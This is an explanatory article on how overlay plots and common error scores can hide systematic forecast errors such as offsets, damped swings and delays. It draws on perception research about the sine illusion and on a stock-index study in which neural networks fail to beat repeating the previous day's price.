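# How a forecast curve that looks close can hide systematic error in time-series models

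## How forecasts are made, scored and plotted

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the hourly load on a power grid, the daily closing value of a stock index or the level of a river. Time-series forecasting estimates later values of the series from earlier ones, sometimes with the help of other variables. The methods range from one-line rules to large neural networks. People who build forecasting models commonly check them with an overlay plot, which shows the actual and predicted series as two lines on the same axes, and with the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A forecast can do well on both checks and still have systematic error, meaning error with a pattern that someone could describe in advance, such as a constant offset, a delay or swings that are too small.

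### Origins and horizons

The forecast origin is the last time step whose value the forecaster knows, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead being forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write the forecast as ŷₜ₊ₕ = g(Xₜ, θ). The model g, with parameters θ, uses Xₜ, everything known at the origin t, to estimate the value h steps later. A forecast is one-step if h = 1 and multi-step if h is larger. The two can be very different problems, because the latest values may matter most one step ahead but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where only trend and season may still be useful.

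With a fixed origin, the model forecasts the whole test period from a single starting point, without receiving any of the actual values from that period. With a rolling origin, the evaluator moves the starting point forward, gives the model the actual values up to that point and collects a new forecast. The evaluator may refit the model each time or keep its parameters fixed.

An overlay plot looks different depending on whether the forecast origin is fixed or rolls forward. The persistence forecast, also called the naive forecast, repeats the last observed value. It appears as a flat line from a fixed origin, but as a copy of the actual series shifted one step to the right when the origin rolls forward one step at a time. Any model whose forecasts stay close to the latest observed value will produce a similar curve in the rolling plot, whether or not it can predict how the series will change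 next.

Rolling evaluation is still useful. A single origin gives only one forecast for each horizon, and according to R Project documentation, an outlier or a sudden change of level can let a poor model beat a more appropriate one in such a test. Rolling evaluation is also closer to how most forecasters work, since they receive new data as time passes.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually split a series chronologically into training, validation and test data. They fit the model's parameters on the training data, use the validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and keep the test data for the final score. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) tests on the 359 days from 24 June 2024, uses the 180 days before that for tuning and early stopping, and trains on all earlier days. The test period has 48 origins,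 seven days apart, and from each one every model configuration forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses, which makes 48 × 30 × 38 = 54,720 forecasts per configuration. All 48 origins are Sundays, so the one-day-ahead score covers only Mondays.

Chronological order matters when splitting the data because a random split would let a model learn from days later than those it is tested on. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that smoothing or rescaling the whole series before the split can also leak information from the future.

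Neural networks train in repeated passes over the training data, called epochs. A loss curve plots the loss against the number of epochs, usually with one line for training data and another for validation data. In *Learning Curves*, a lesson from Imperial College London, Wang gives the usual interpretation, in which high loss on both lines means underfitting and low loss on both means a good fit. Low training loss with high validation loss means overfitting, where the model has matched the training data too closely to predict other data well. Google's *Overfitting* also treats diverging curves as a sign of overfitting. The curves show how well a model carries over from one stretch of data to another, but not whether it forecasts better than a simple rule. Developers also often compute the loss on rescaled data, so a small loss may mean little in the original units.

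### The common scores

A residual is the actual value minus the predicted value at one time step, eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ, so it is positive when the forecast is too low. Some forecasters and the textbook chapter *Error measures* instead subtract the actual value from the predicted one, so anyone comparing signed errors from two sources has to check which convention each uses. In the formulas below, n is the number of forecasts, ȳ is the mean of the actual values and m is the mean of the predicted values.

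| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean residual | (1/n) Σ eₜ |
| Mean squared error (MSE) | (1/n) Σ eₜ² |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √MSE |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | (1/n) Σ ∣eₜ∣ |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | (100/n) Σ ∣eₜ / yₜ∣ |
| Correlation (r) | Σ (yₜ − ȳ)(ŷₜ − m) / √[Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² · Σ (ŷₜ − m)²] |
| R-squared (R²) | 1 − Σ eₜ² / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² |
| Autocorrelation at lag k | Σ (yₜ − ȳ)(yₜ₋ₖ − ȳ) / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² |

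A forecast is biased if its mean residual is not zero. *Error measures* gives a small example in which a biased forecast is more accurate than an unbiased one. Demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A constant forecast of 11 has no bias and an MAE of 1. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is half a unit too low every month, so its MAE is 0.5.

The same example shows how squared and absolute errors differ. If one demand of 10 becomes 20, the two MAEs rise to 1.8 and 1.5 but stay in the same order. The MSEs rise from 1 and 0.25 to 9 and 11.25, which reverses their order because squaring gives the one large miss so much weight. Minimising squared error also pushes a model's forecasts towards the mean of the possible outcomes, while minimising absolute error pushes them towards the median.

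MAPE makes errors comparable between large and small series, but it is undefined when an actual value is zero. It is also asymmetric, since a forecast of 10 for a demand of 8 is 25% off, while a forecast of 8 for a demand of 10 is only 20% off. MAPE also depends on the level of the series, so adding 1,000 to every actual and predicted value shrinks it without changing the residuals.

Correlation measures whether the forecast and the observations rise and fall together in a linear way. A constant offset or a wrong scale does not lower it, so a forecast can have a correlation of 1 with the observations and still be wrong at every step, as EUMeTrain's *Correlation coefficient* explains for weather forecasts. R-squared does fall when the forecast has a constant offset. It compares the forecast's squared error with the squared error from always predicting the average of the test data, so an R-squared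 of 0.9 means the forecast has a tenth of that error. Some papers report the square of the correlation as R-squared, and that version does not detect a constant offset or a wrong scale.

Always forecasting the average is a weak baseline for any series with a trend or a strong cycle. In OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, a regression of Australian air passenger numbers on rice production in Guinea reaches an R-squared of 0.958, though the two series are unrelated except that both grew. The warning sign is high autocorrelation in the residuals, meaning that each one resembles the one before it. If the model had used all the information in its data, the residuals would look like noise.

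### Simple baselines

Persistence is a stronger baseline. It repeats the latest observed value, so ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ. For a series with a regular cycle of length s, the seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, which for horizons up to s gives ŷₜ₊ₕ = yₜ₊ₕ₋ₛ. With hourly data and s = 24, the forecast for 3 p.m. is the value at 3 p.m. yesterday. These rules forecast better than their simplicity suggests. On a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, persistence is the best forecast available, which is why it is hard to beat on prices. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study of several businesses in which half of the forecasts did not improve on persistence.

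Skill puts this comparison into a number. For horizon h it is

skill(h) = 1 − (model's error at h) / (persistence's error at h),

where the error may be the RMSE or the MAE. Zero means no better than persistence, and a negative value means worse. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, explains the need for it: weather forecasts may be more accurate in some periods simply because the weather was easier to forecast. A related measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides the MAE by the MAE of a naive or seasonal naive forecast on the training data. A value below 1 beats that baseline, although the comparison is unfair to a forecast made many steps ahead if the baseline looks only one step ahead.

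A model's measured skill depends partly on how it is tested. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, studied daily concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at a station in Elche, Spain. They trained XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on 2023. It beat persistence at every horizon from one to seven days, with skill between 0.231 and 0.299. They then ran a rolling-origin test over 2020–2023, refitting the model each month. One day ahead, XGBoost's mean skill fell to −0.192, and it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 monthly tests. SARIMA, a classical statistical model with seasonal terms, had positive mean skill at every horizon in the rolling test, from 0.027 at one day to 0.203 at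 six days.

The rolling origin does not explain the whole drop. The second test also covers three more years, and its first models were trained only on 2017–2019, a period that began with almost half the daily records missing. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a larger PM10 study, reports that its static-split model stopped training about 637 days before the test began at the median European station, while the rolling version was refitted up to each origin. Comparing the two protocols in that study therefore also means comparing an old model with a recently trained one. The Elche figures show only that comfortable skill in one test year did not guarantee skill in the others.

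### One curve and three wrong forecasts

Suppose that a quantity follows a perfect daily cycle, yₜ = 100 + 10 sin(2πt/24), with t in hours. It swings between 90 and 110. Forecast A is 2 units too high throughout, forecast B has swings 20% too small, and forecast C has the right shape but runs one hour late. Over whole days, the scores are these:

| | A: too high | B: too flat | C: late |
|---|---|---|---|
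| Prediction | yₜ + 2 | 100 + 8 sin(2πt/24) | yₜ₋₁ |
| Mean residual | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| RMSE | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.85 |
| MAE | 2.00 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| MAPE | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| R-squared | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Correlation | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Skill over persistence (RMSE) | −0.08 | 0.23 | 0 |

A sine wave with an amplitude of 10 has a variance of 10²/2 = 50. Forecast A has an MSE of 4, so its R-squared is 1 − 4/50 = 0.92.

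All three forecasts look close in an overlay plot. On a vertical axis from 0 to 120, A's 2-unit offset takes up less than 2% of the chart's height. In a plot of four weeks, C's one-hour delay takes up 1/672 of the chart's width.

No single score distinguishes the three faults. The mean residual is nonzero for A but zero for both B and C. The correlation is 1 for A and B and only slightly lower for C. The RMSE differs for all three, but it measures only the size of the error. If A's offset were 1.85 instead of 2, A and C would have the same RMSE despite their different faults.

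A combination of measures does better. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* asks forecasting centres to break their squared-error skill score into parts for phase, amplitude and bias. The MSE itself splits in a similar way:

MSE = (mean residual)² + (s_f − s_y)² + 2 s_f s_y (1 − r),

where s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the predicted and the actual series. For A the terms are 4, 0 and 0; for B they are 0, 2 and 0; for C they are 0, 0 and 3.41. Real forecasts are rarely so tidy. They mix the faults, and random scatter lowers the correlation just as a delay does, so a large third term does not by itself prove that a forecast is late.

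Forecast C is the persistence forecast, which repeats the previous hour's value and uses no information about the daily cycle. Its correlation of 0.97 is the autocorrelation of the series at a lag of one hour. For any series whose mean and variance hold steady, the R-squared of one-step persistence is about 2r₁ − 1, where r₁ is that autocorrelation. Here this gives 0.93. Persistence therefore scores higher when the series is smoother from one step to the next. Forecast A, with an R-squared of 0.92, has a larger RMSE than persistence. The seasonal naive forecast, which copies the value from the same hour of the previous day, would have no error on this series.

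*Forecast verification* lists comparing forecasts and observations by eye among the "oldest and best" verification methods, but warns that it is not quantitative and is prone to subjective bias. Both points apply to the sine curve. An overlay plot would expose a forecast 30 units off or half a day late, but A, B and C would all pass. What does a close visual match establish about a forecast, and what else must the forecaster check?

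## How people judge two curves drawn together

In an overlay plot, the vertical gap between the two curves shows the size of each residual. Experiments on graph reading suggest that people instead judge something closer to the shortest gap, which is nearly horizontal where the curves are steep. Two curves can therefore look close even if they reach the same height at different times.

### Vertical and shortest gaps

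Suppose that two curves run parallel for a short stretch, with slope m and a vertical gap g between them. The slope is the one on the page, in millimetres up per millimetre across, so it depends on the shape of the chart as well as on the data. The shortest line between the curves meets both at right angles, and its length is about

g / √(1 + m²).

The perpendicular distance between the curves equals the vertical gap where they are level. It is 71% of the vertical gap where the slope is 1 (45 degrees) and 32% where the slope is 3.

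Late forecasts benefit most when people judge by the shortest gap between the curves. If the forecast lies a distance d to the right of the actual series, and the series has slope m, the vertical gap is about md and the shortest gap is about md / √(1 + m²). The vertical gap keeps growing as the slope rises, but the shortest gap never exceeds d. A late forecast therefore has its largest errors where the series moves fastest, which is also where the shortest gap understates them most.

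On a chart 20 cm wide and 10 cm high that covers four weeks on an axis from 0 to 120, the one-hour-late forecast of the daily sine wave sits 0.3 mm to the right of the actual series. At the steepest points the forecast is off by 2.6 units, or 2.2 mm vertically, but the shortest distance between the two curves is still only 0.3 mm, less than the thickness of a one-point line. Although the forecast whose swings were 20% too small is never off by more than 2 units, it is easier to spot because its largest errors fall at the peaks and troughs, where its curve stops 1.7 mm short of the actual series.

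### From a trade chart to the sine illusion

In *Graphical Perception* (1984), the Bell Laboratories statisticians Cleveland and McGill drew nine panels of curves and found it almost impossible to see how the differences between the curves varied. The curves in each panel seem to get closer from left to right, but in one panel the vertical gap is constant, as the vision scientist Bach notes in *Sine Illusion*. Cleveland and McGill's explanation was that the brain tends to judge the minimum distance between curves rather than the vertical distance. They did not test the effect on other people because they thought it was too striking to need testing.

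Cleveland and McGill found the same problem in William Playfair's 18th-century chart of England's trade with the East Indies, where the gap between the import and export curves is the trade balance. The balance against England rose and fell sharply around 1760, which is easy to miss in Playfair's chart. They recommend graphing the difference separately, which makes the change obvious. Readers can then judge the positions of points instead of the lengths of gaps between curves. Their experiments with bar charts help explain why this works, since participants judged positions along a common scale 1.4 to 2.5 times as accurately as they judged lengths.

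Later researchers named the effect the sine illusion, after a demonstration in which vertical lines of equal length, centred along a sine curve, look longer at the peaks and troughs than on the slopes. To test how well the geometry predicts the illusion, Vanderplas and Hofmann's *Signs of the Sine Illusion* had 125 people adjust such a figure until the lines looked equal. A setting of 0 left the lines unchanged, and a setting of 1 lengthened each by the full factor of √(1 + m²), where m is the curve's slope. People who started from 0 stopped at about 0.14 on average, and people who started from 1 stopped at about 0.67. The illusion is therefore real but weaker than the formula implies. At the midpoint of those averages, about 0.40, a gap on a slope of 3 would look a little over half its true size, compared with about a third if the full factor applied.

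Vanderplas and Hofmann also give an example from real data. In a plot of daily US gasoline prices, the steep fall at the end of 2008 seems to have little scatter around it, although prices in October 2008 varied more than in the months before.

### The gridline experiment

Knittel, Awuah and colleagues (2024), in *Gridlines Mitigate Sine Illusion in Line Charts*, used a task closer to reading an overlay plot. They recruited 62 people online, of whom 31 finished, giving 50,777 valid trials. Each chart showed two companies' revenue as rising lines, steeper at Time 2 than at Time 1, and half the charts were mirror images. Participants chose the time at which the gap between the companies was larger.

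The illusion makes the gap on the steeper stretch look too small, which biases people towards choosing Time 1 as the larger gap. Participants were right 89% of the time when the gap was larger at Time 1, but only 61% of the time when it was larger at Time 2. With plain lines, they did worse than chance once the smaller gap was more than about 70% of the larger one.

Across all trials with a correct answer, accuracy was 66.5% with plain lines, 72.1% with gridlines and 61.2% with dotted lines. Vertical gridlines that passed through the two marked times helped slightly more than gridlines that missed them (73.5% against 70.9%). The gridlines seem to have weakened the illusion without making people better at judging gaps in general. When the illusion favoured the right answer, the odds of choosing it were 2.75 times as high with plain lines as with gridlines.

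Knittel and colleagues then rescored the answers as if participants had been comparing other distances. The perpendicular distance from the lower line explained the answers better than the vertical distance did, and the distance measured at right angles to the bisector of the angle between the curves explained them better still. The last two distances are almost the same when the curves are nearly parallel. The charts had only a few straight segments, so the percentages may not apply to a year of hourly forecasts, but the error should be in the same direction.

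The same preference appears when people judge a straight line through a cloud of points. Braun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Validation by Eye*, asked 46 people whether such lines were too steep, too flat or about right, and 64 others to set the slope themselves. Both groups preferred lines that were too steep, as they would if they were minimising perpendicular rather than vertical distances. About 35% of the people who judged ready-made lines accepted slopes that were three times as far off as the 95% confidence interval allowed. In a second experiment, with 108 people, the researchers drew the vertical error from each point to the line. This reduced the preference for steep lines but did not make the judgments more accurate overall. Most participants rated their own statistical expertise as low to middling, so experts might do better.

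### Plots as sanity checks

Hewamalage and colleagues argue that forecasters should use plots mostly for sanity checks and base their decisions on error measures. Their example is a persistence forecast of a random walk, updated at every step. At two marked points, the forecast is much closer to the actual curve horizontally than vertically, and they say the short horizontal distance makes the forecast look good. This agrees with Cleveland and McGill's account, because the horizontal gap on a steep stretch is nearly equal to the shortest gap. A plot can also make a good forecast look bad. Practitioners may reject the flat line of a fixed-origin persistence forecast as unrealistic, even when no better forecast exists.

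Visual judgment can still be useful for choosing a model. *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (2018) reports that the choices of almost 700 participants, including professional forecasters, performed at least as well as a standard algorithm's and were better at avoiding the worst models. But deciding whether a series has a trend or a seasonal pattern is a different task from judging how far a forecast missed. People also seem to be poor at allowing for overfitting. According to *Humans neglect complexity in predictive model selection*, people who could see the data behind competing models paid too little attention to the models' complexity.

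### How the shape of a chart hides gaps

A vertical axis that covers a wide range shrinks every gap. In the first of three experiments in *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019), 40 people rated how much the values in a chart differed or how quickly they changed. The same change looked larger when the axis began at 25% or 50% instead of zero, in line charts as much as in bar charts. In a later experiment with bar charts, the effect persisted even when participants also had to read off the values, and they judged the size of the change no less accurately. Each chart showed one series of two or three values, but a gap between two series should shrink in the same way. A 2-unit offset is five times as tall on an axis from 88 to 112 as on one from 0 to 120. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026), a classification of misleading charts, lists a needlessly wide axis as a distortion.

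Narrowing the vertical axis does much less to expose a delay, because it makes the curves steeper as well as the gaps taller. In the four-week chart of the sine wave, changing the axis to 88–112 raises the late forecast's largest vertical gap from 2.2 to 10.9 mm but leaves the shortest gap at 0.3 mm. Only giving each hour more width will separate the curves. *Impacts of aspect ratio on task accuracy in parallel coordinates* (2024) describes a common guideline, which is to choose the aspect ratio so that the average slope is 45 degrees. Vanderplas and Hofmann warn that following this guideline can make the sine illusion worse, and it will if the curves were flatter before.

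On a chart that covers a long time span, the delay between the two curves can become too small to see. Long spans may also encourage people to read only the broad shape. In *Evaluating Line Chart Strategies for Mitigating Density of Temporal Data* (2025), participants predicted whether a series would rise, fall or stay the same a month later. Their predictions did not differ significantly between a standard line chart and an aggregated one. The charts showed no forecast curve, so this is only indirect evidence about overlay plots.

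Line thickness can hide the gap between two curves completely. A line of thickness w covers a vertical distance of w√(1 + m²) on a slope of m, so two such lines touch whenever the vertical gap between their centres is smaller than this. On a slope of 3, a one-point line covers about 1.1 mm vertically, so even a viewer who knows to look for vertical gaps cannot see one smaller than that.

### Plots that separate the faults

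Plotting the residuals over time removes the need to compare two curves. A zoomed window keeps both curves but gives each time step more room. A scatter plot can show predicted values against actual values or, as a harder test, predicted changes against actual changes. For the second version, the forecaster subtracts the last known value from both, plotting ŷₜ₊ₕ − yₜ against yₜ₊ₕ − yₜ. The three sine-wave forecasts look like this, with the window on a chart of the same size as before:

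| Plot | Too high by 2 | Swings 20% too small | One hour late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals over time | Level line at −2 | Wave of amplitude 2, in step with the series | Wave of amplitude 2.6, peaking 5.5 hours before the series |
| 48-hour window, axis from 88 to 112 | Curve 8 mm too high | Peaks and troughs 8 mm short | Curve 4 mm too far right |
| Predicted against actual values | Line parallel to the diagonal, 2 units above it | Line flatter than the diagonal | Thin loop around the diagonal |
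| Predicted against actual one-hour changes | Line parallel to the diagonal, 2 units above it | Wide loop around the diagonal | Level line at zero |

A residual plot doesn't show the series. The damped forecast and the late one both leave wave-shaped residuals, which can be told apart only by their timing relative to the series, so the series has to be plotted in a panel above, on the same time axis. Plotting software also tends to stretch small residuals to fill the panel. Adding the persistence forecast's residuals gives readers a way to judge their size.

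A residual plot is also an unreliable way to judge bias by eye. In an experiment with 420 people, Moritz and colleagues found that estimates of a line graph's average are pulled towards the stretch where the line varies most. Long (2026) reanalysed the data in *Are Average Estimates in Line Graphs Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability?* For dots spaced evenly along the path of the line, the effect nearly vanished when Long measured errors against the average of the displayed dots instead of the underlying series. For continuous lines the two averages are the same, so the original result stood. The experiment did not include residual plots, but it is a reason to calculate the mean residual rather than estimate it by eye.

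A zoomed window leaves out the rest of the series, and an author can pick one where the forecast looks good. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that plot forecasts for a handful of arbitrarily chosen series as proof that a method works. It is safer to fix a rule in advance, such as showing the windows with the largest residuals along with several chosen at random.

Both scatter plots discard the order of events, so neither can show whether the misses came in a single bad week. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend plotting forecasts against actual values because, without a time axis, readers can't be misled by how close two curves are horizontally. On a smooth series, however, the points for a late forecast still fall near the diagonal. The plot of changes reveals the delay, but it can make a different kind of forecast look better than it is. If a series is pure noise around a fixed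 average, always forecasting that average gives a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and actual changes, because unusually high values tend to precede a fall. A level line at zero shows that the model predicts no change, but not that a better forecast was possible, since the best available forecast of a random walk produces the same line.

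## A stock index forecast that repeats yesterday's price

The daily closing level of a stock index behaves much like a random walk, so a model that roughly repeats the last price is hard to beat, and its forecasts look excellent on a chart. *Cryptocurrency Price Forecasting Using Machine Learning* (2025) contains a typical misreading. It reports predicted prices for the cryptocurrency XRP that lie close to the actual ones, even at turning points, and concludes that its neural network is "genuinely understanding the market's rhythm". Repeating the last price would also follow the actual price closely and would reproduce every turning point one step late. One reported MSE is 0.000911, which has a square root of 0.030, but this figure means little until someone compares it with the error of repeating the last price.

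Sitaula and Opitz (2026) made that comparison for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*.

### Forecasting the next day's close

Sitaula and Opitz used daily data from January 2006 to July 2025. Their models forecast the next day's closing level from nine inputs: the latest close, five market and economic series (expected volatility, the dollar, interest rates, unemployment and consumer sentiment), and three indicators that traders compute from past prices. The test period was about the last 966 trading days, starting in September 2021.

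Sitaula and Opitz compared linear regression with two kinds of neural network. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a summary of the earlier steps to the next one. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with added gates that control what the summary keeps. Each network received the last five days of data. They tried 24 network designs and trained each one 30 times from different random starting weights, for a total of 720 networks.

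The table gives their main results, showing each RMSE and its ratio to the RMSE of persistence. The figures for single networks are averages over 30 runs, and the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation between runs. An ensemble averages the forecasts of ten networks of the same design.

| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | RMSE relative to persistence | MAPE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
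| Persistence | 53.16 | 1 | 0.817% | 0.9973 |
| Best linear model (lasso) | 54.63 | 1.028 | 0.864% | 0.9971 |
| Best single-layer LSTM | 54.06 ± 0.56 | 1.017 | 0.843% | 0.9972 |
| Best multi-layer LSTM | 54.41 ± 0.50 | 1.024 | 0.847% | 0.9971 |
| Most stable single-layer RNN | 56.27 ± 0.83 | 1.059 | 0.881% | 0.9970 |
| Best multi-layer RNN | 53.97 ± 0.31 | 1.015 | 0.837% | 0.9972 |
| LSTM ensemble | 53.90 | 1.014 | – | – |
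| RNN ensemble | 53.71 | 1.010 | – | – |

None of the designs or the five linear models had a lower average RMSE than persistence. The closest was a three-layer RNN, whose average RMSE was 0.81 points higher. The correlations differed only in the fourth decimal place.

Readers can't tell these forecasts apart on an overlay plot either. On a chart 20 cm wide, each of the 966 days takes up 0.2 mm, less than the thickness of a one-point line. A forecast one day late would appear to lie on top of the actual curve.

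### Testing whether the difference is more than chance

A gap of less than one point in RMSE could be luck. The Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to compare two forecasts of the same series, begins with the difference between their losses at each step. With squared errors, this is

dₜ = (model's error at t)² − (persistence's error at t)².

The test statistic is the average of dₜ divided by its standard error. If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, the statistic should fall between about −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of samples. Forecasts several steps ahead have overlapping errors, so the standard error must allow for autocorrelation in dₜ. A standard small-sample correction then multiplies the statistic by

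√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n],

where n is the number of forecasts and h is the horizon. The correction hardly matters for 966 one-day forecasts, but it shrinks the statistic by about 10% for 200 forecasts made 20 days ahead.

Sitaula and Opitz applied the test to the two ensembles because averaging ten networks reduces the variation from random starting weights. The statistic was 1.35 for the LSTM ensemble (p = 0.18) and 1.15 for the RNN ensemble (p = 0.25). Persistence did better than both, but neither difference was significant.

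As Sitaula and Opitz point out, this result does not prove that the forecasts are equally good. The average dₜ for the LSTM ensemble was 79.5 squared points, so a statistic of 1.35 implies a standard error of about 59 and a 95% interval from about −36 to 195. Converted to RMSE, the ensemble could be anywhere from 0.3 points better than persistence to 1.8 points worse, so four years of daily data are enough to rule out a large improvement but not a small one.

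### Why a well-trained model copies the last price

Suppose that the index is a random walk without drift, so that yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + εₜ₊₁, where the daily change ε has mean zero and variance σ² and nobody can predict it. If a model forecasts the value f, its expected squared error, given everything known on day t, is

E[(yₜ₊₁ − f)²] = σ² + (yₜ − f)².

No model can reduce the first term. The second term is zero only if f = yₜ, so the closer training gets to the minimum, the more closely the model copies the last price. A linear regression reaches the minimum with a weight of 1 on the latest close and 0 on every other input. A neural network learns approximately the same rule.

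*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026) states more generally that when the expected price change is always zero, repeating the last price minimises squared error, even if volatility varies from day to day. It also minimises absolute error if rises and falls are equally likely.

A trained model usually does slightly worse than an exact copy because it has to estimate its weights from noisy data, whereas persistence has the right weights by definition. *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) notes that if returns are unpredictable, a fitted regression will on average have a larger squared error than the simple benchmark. Sitaula and Opitz offer a similar explanation for their linear models. The index also climbed well above its training range during the test, which may have contributed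 to the error. If a model put a weight of 0.998 on the latest close instead of 1, with nothing to offset the difference, its forecast at an index level of 6,000 would be 12 points too low.

A forecast of returns instead of prices no longer looks like a copy of yesterday's price, but a model without useful information still ends up at a simple rule. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast US market returns using up to 12,000 features derived from standard economic predictors. They used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They prove that if none of the features helps to predict returns, the best penalty is infinite. All the weights then shrink to zero, and the model forecasts the historical average return. This is equivalent to forecasting the last price plus a small constant growth.

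Their real-data results agree with this theory, because the complex models failed to beat the historical average. Without a penalty, the test error peaked when there were as many features as observations, then fell as they added more features, but it always stayed above the historical average's error. Someone who compared only the large models with each other could have mistaken the falling error for growing skill.

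### An R-squared of 0.994 for predicting no change

R-squared compares a forecast's squared error with the variance of the test data. On a random walk, a persistence forecast with a rolling origin has an expected squared error of σ², the variance of one day's change. The variance of the prices is much larger, because a random walk wanders away from its starting point.

The variance of any set of numbers is half the average squared difference between two of them picked at random. On a random walk, two days that are k steps apart have an expected squared difference of kσ². Two days picked at random from a test period of n days are about n/3 steps apart on average. The expected variance of the prices is therefore about ½ × (n/3) × σ² = nσ²/6, which gives

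R² ≈ 1 − σ² / (nσ²/6) = 1 − 6/n.

For 966 days, the formula gives an R-squared of 0.994. This approximation assumes a random walk without drift and uses the expected variance of the prices, which can differ widely from the variance in a single walk. Drift increases the variance of the prices and so raises R-squared further. The result is still close to that for the real index, where the correlation of 0.9973 for persistence implies an R-squared of about 2 × 0.9973 − 1 = 0.9946.

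The formula depends only on the length of the test. Persistence has an expected R-squared of about 0.90 over 60 days, 0.976 over 250 days and 0.998 over 2,500 days, although it predicts no change every day. A developer can therefore raise the score just by testing over a longer period.

The same thing happens over much shorter horizons. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) used six families of foundation models to forecast S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 futures from 5 minutes to two hours ahead. Foundation models are networks pretrained on large collections of series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. The correlation between predicted and actual prices was at least 0.9996 for every model and horizon, but it was higher for persistence.

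Suppose the forecaster has to make all 966 S&P 500 forecasts on the last day of training. The price h days later is the last known price plus h unpredictable changes, so the best forecast for every future day is still the last known price, and the chart shows a flat line. The expected squared error at h days is hσ², which averages about nσ²/2 over the whole test. R-squared is then about 1 − (n/2)/(n/6) = −2, and the RMSE is about 22 times as large as before.

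Persistence is the best available forecast in both tests. The rolling version does better because it receives the actual price every day, so errors don't accumulate. It also looks better because readers judge curves by the horizontal gaps between them. The flat line cannot have a positive R-squared, because even the best constant forecast, the average of the test data, has an R-squared of exactly zero, and nobody knows that average in advance.

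### How 55 points can become 34

Persistence is hard to beat, yet many papers report large improvements on stock indices. Sitaula and Opitz blame three practices in particular: smoothing the test data, leaving out persistence and reporting only the best of many runs. They estimate that together these can produce a reported RMSE of about 34 points when the true figure is about 55.

Researchers often smooth prices with wavelets, which removes rapid fluctuations. Training on smoothed prices is legitimate if the researcher scores the forecasts against actual prices. But some researchers smooth the test data too, which removes part of the movement that the model failed to predict. Sitaula and Opitz put the effect at 10 to 20 points.

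The mechanism is easy to check with a simpler smoother that replaces each test price with the average of the closes on that day, the day before and the day after. The persistence forecast for day t + 1 is still yₜ, but its error against the smoothed price is (2εₜ₊₁ + εₜ₊₂)/3. On a random walk, this cuts the RMSE by about a quarter, from 53.16 to about 39.6. If persistence repeats the previous smoothed price instead, the RMSE falls to 53.16/√3, or about 30.7. Part of this second reduction comes from leakage, since the smoothed price for day t already includes the close on day t + 1.

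Leaving out persistence removes the evidence that something is wrong. A reader who sees that a model's RMSE is 34 points and knows that the index typically moves by 53 will infer an improvement of more than a third. Running persistence on the same smoothed data would show that persistence's error had dropped too.

Reporting the best of many runs lowers the RMSE by another 1 to 3 points, according to Sitaula and Opitz. This could reverse a conclusion about their own networks. If 30 runs are roughly normally distributed, the best one should be about two standard deviations better than the average. For the best single-layer LSTM, that would be an RMSE of 54.06 − 2 × 0.56, or about 52.9, which would beat persistence. The lowest RMSE among their 180 single-layer RNNs was 52.99. A paper could truthfully report that network, even though every single-layer RNN design averaged at least 3 points worse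 than persistence.

The figure of 34 is less certain than the other results. Sitaula and Opitz's tables cover only the corrected procedure, so they don't show how much each practice contributed. The three-day average suggests the figure is plausible, because smoothing alone can bring even a persistence forecast to between 31 and 40 points.

### Scores that expose the copy

The simplest remedy is to divide the model's RMSE by that of persistence on the same test days, as in the table above. A relative RMSE of 1 means the model is no more accurate than persistence by this measure. Hewamalage and colleagues prefer such ratios because they can be interpreted without knowing the scale of the series. Dividing the errors day by day and then averaging the ratios is less reliable, since one day when the price barely moved can produce an enormous ratio.

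Theil's U, a measure from economics, is closely related. In its most useful form, it expresses both errors as fractions of the previous value:

U = √[ Σ ((ŷₜ₊₁ − yₜ₊₁)/yₜ)² / Σ ((yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)/yₜ)² ].

Persistence has a U of exactly 1. Another statistic also called U divides the RMSE by the sum of the root-mean-square values of the two series. For an index near 5,000 and an error of 53 points, this version is about 0.005, which looks very good but is small mostly because the index level is high. Readers can't interpret a reported U unless the author gives the formula.

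MASE divides a model's error by persistence's error on the training data, which can mislead when a series grows. If an index moves by 0.8% a day on average, and its average level is 2,000 in training and 5,000 in the test, its typical daily move is 16 points in training and 40 in the test. Persistence itself then has a MASE of 2.5, so a model with a MASE of 2.4 would be better than persistence even though its score is far above 1. Comparing the model's MASE with persistence's MASE on the same test data avoids this problem.

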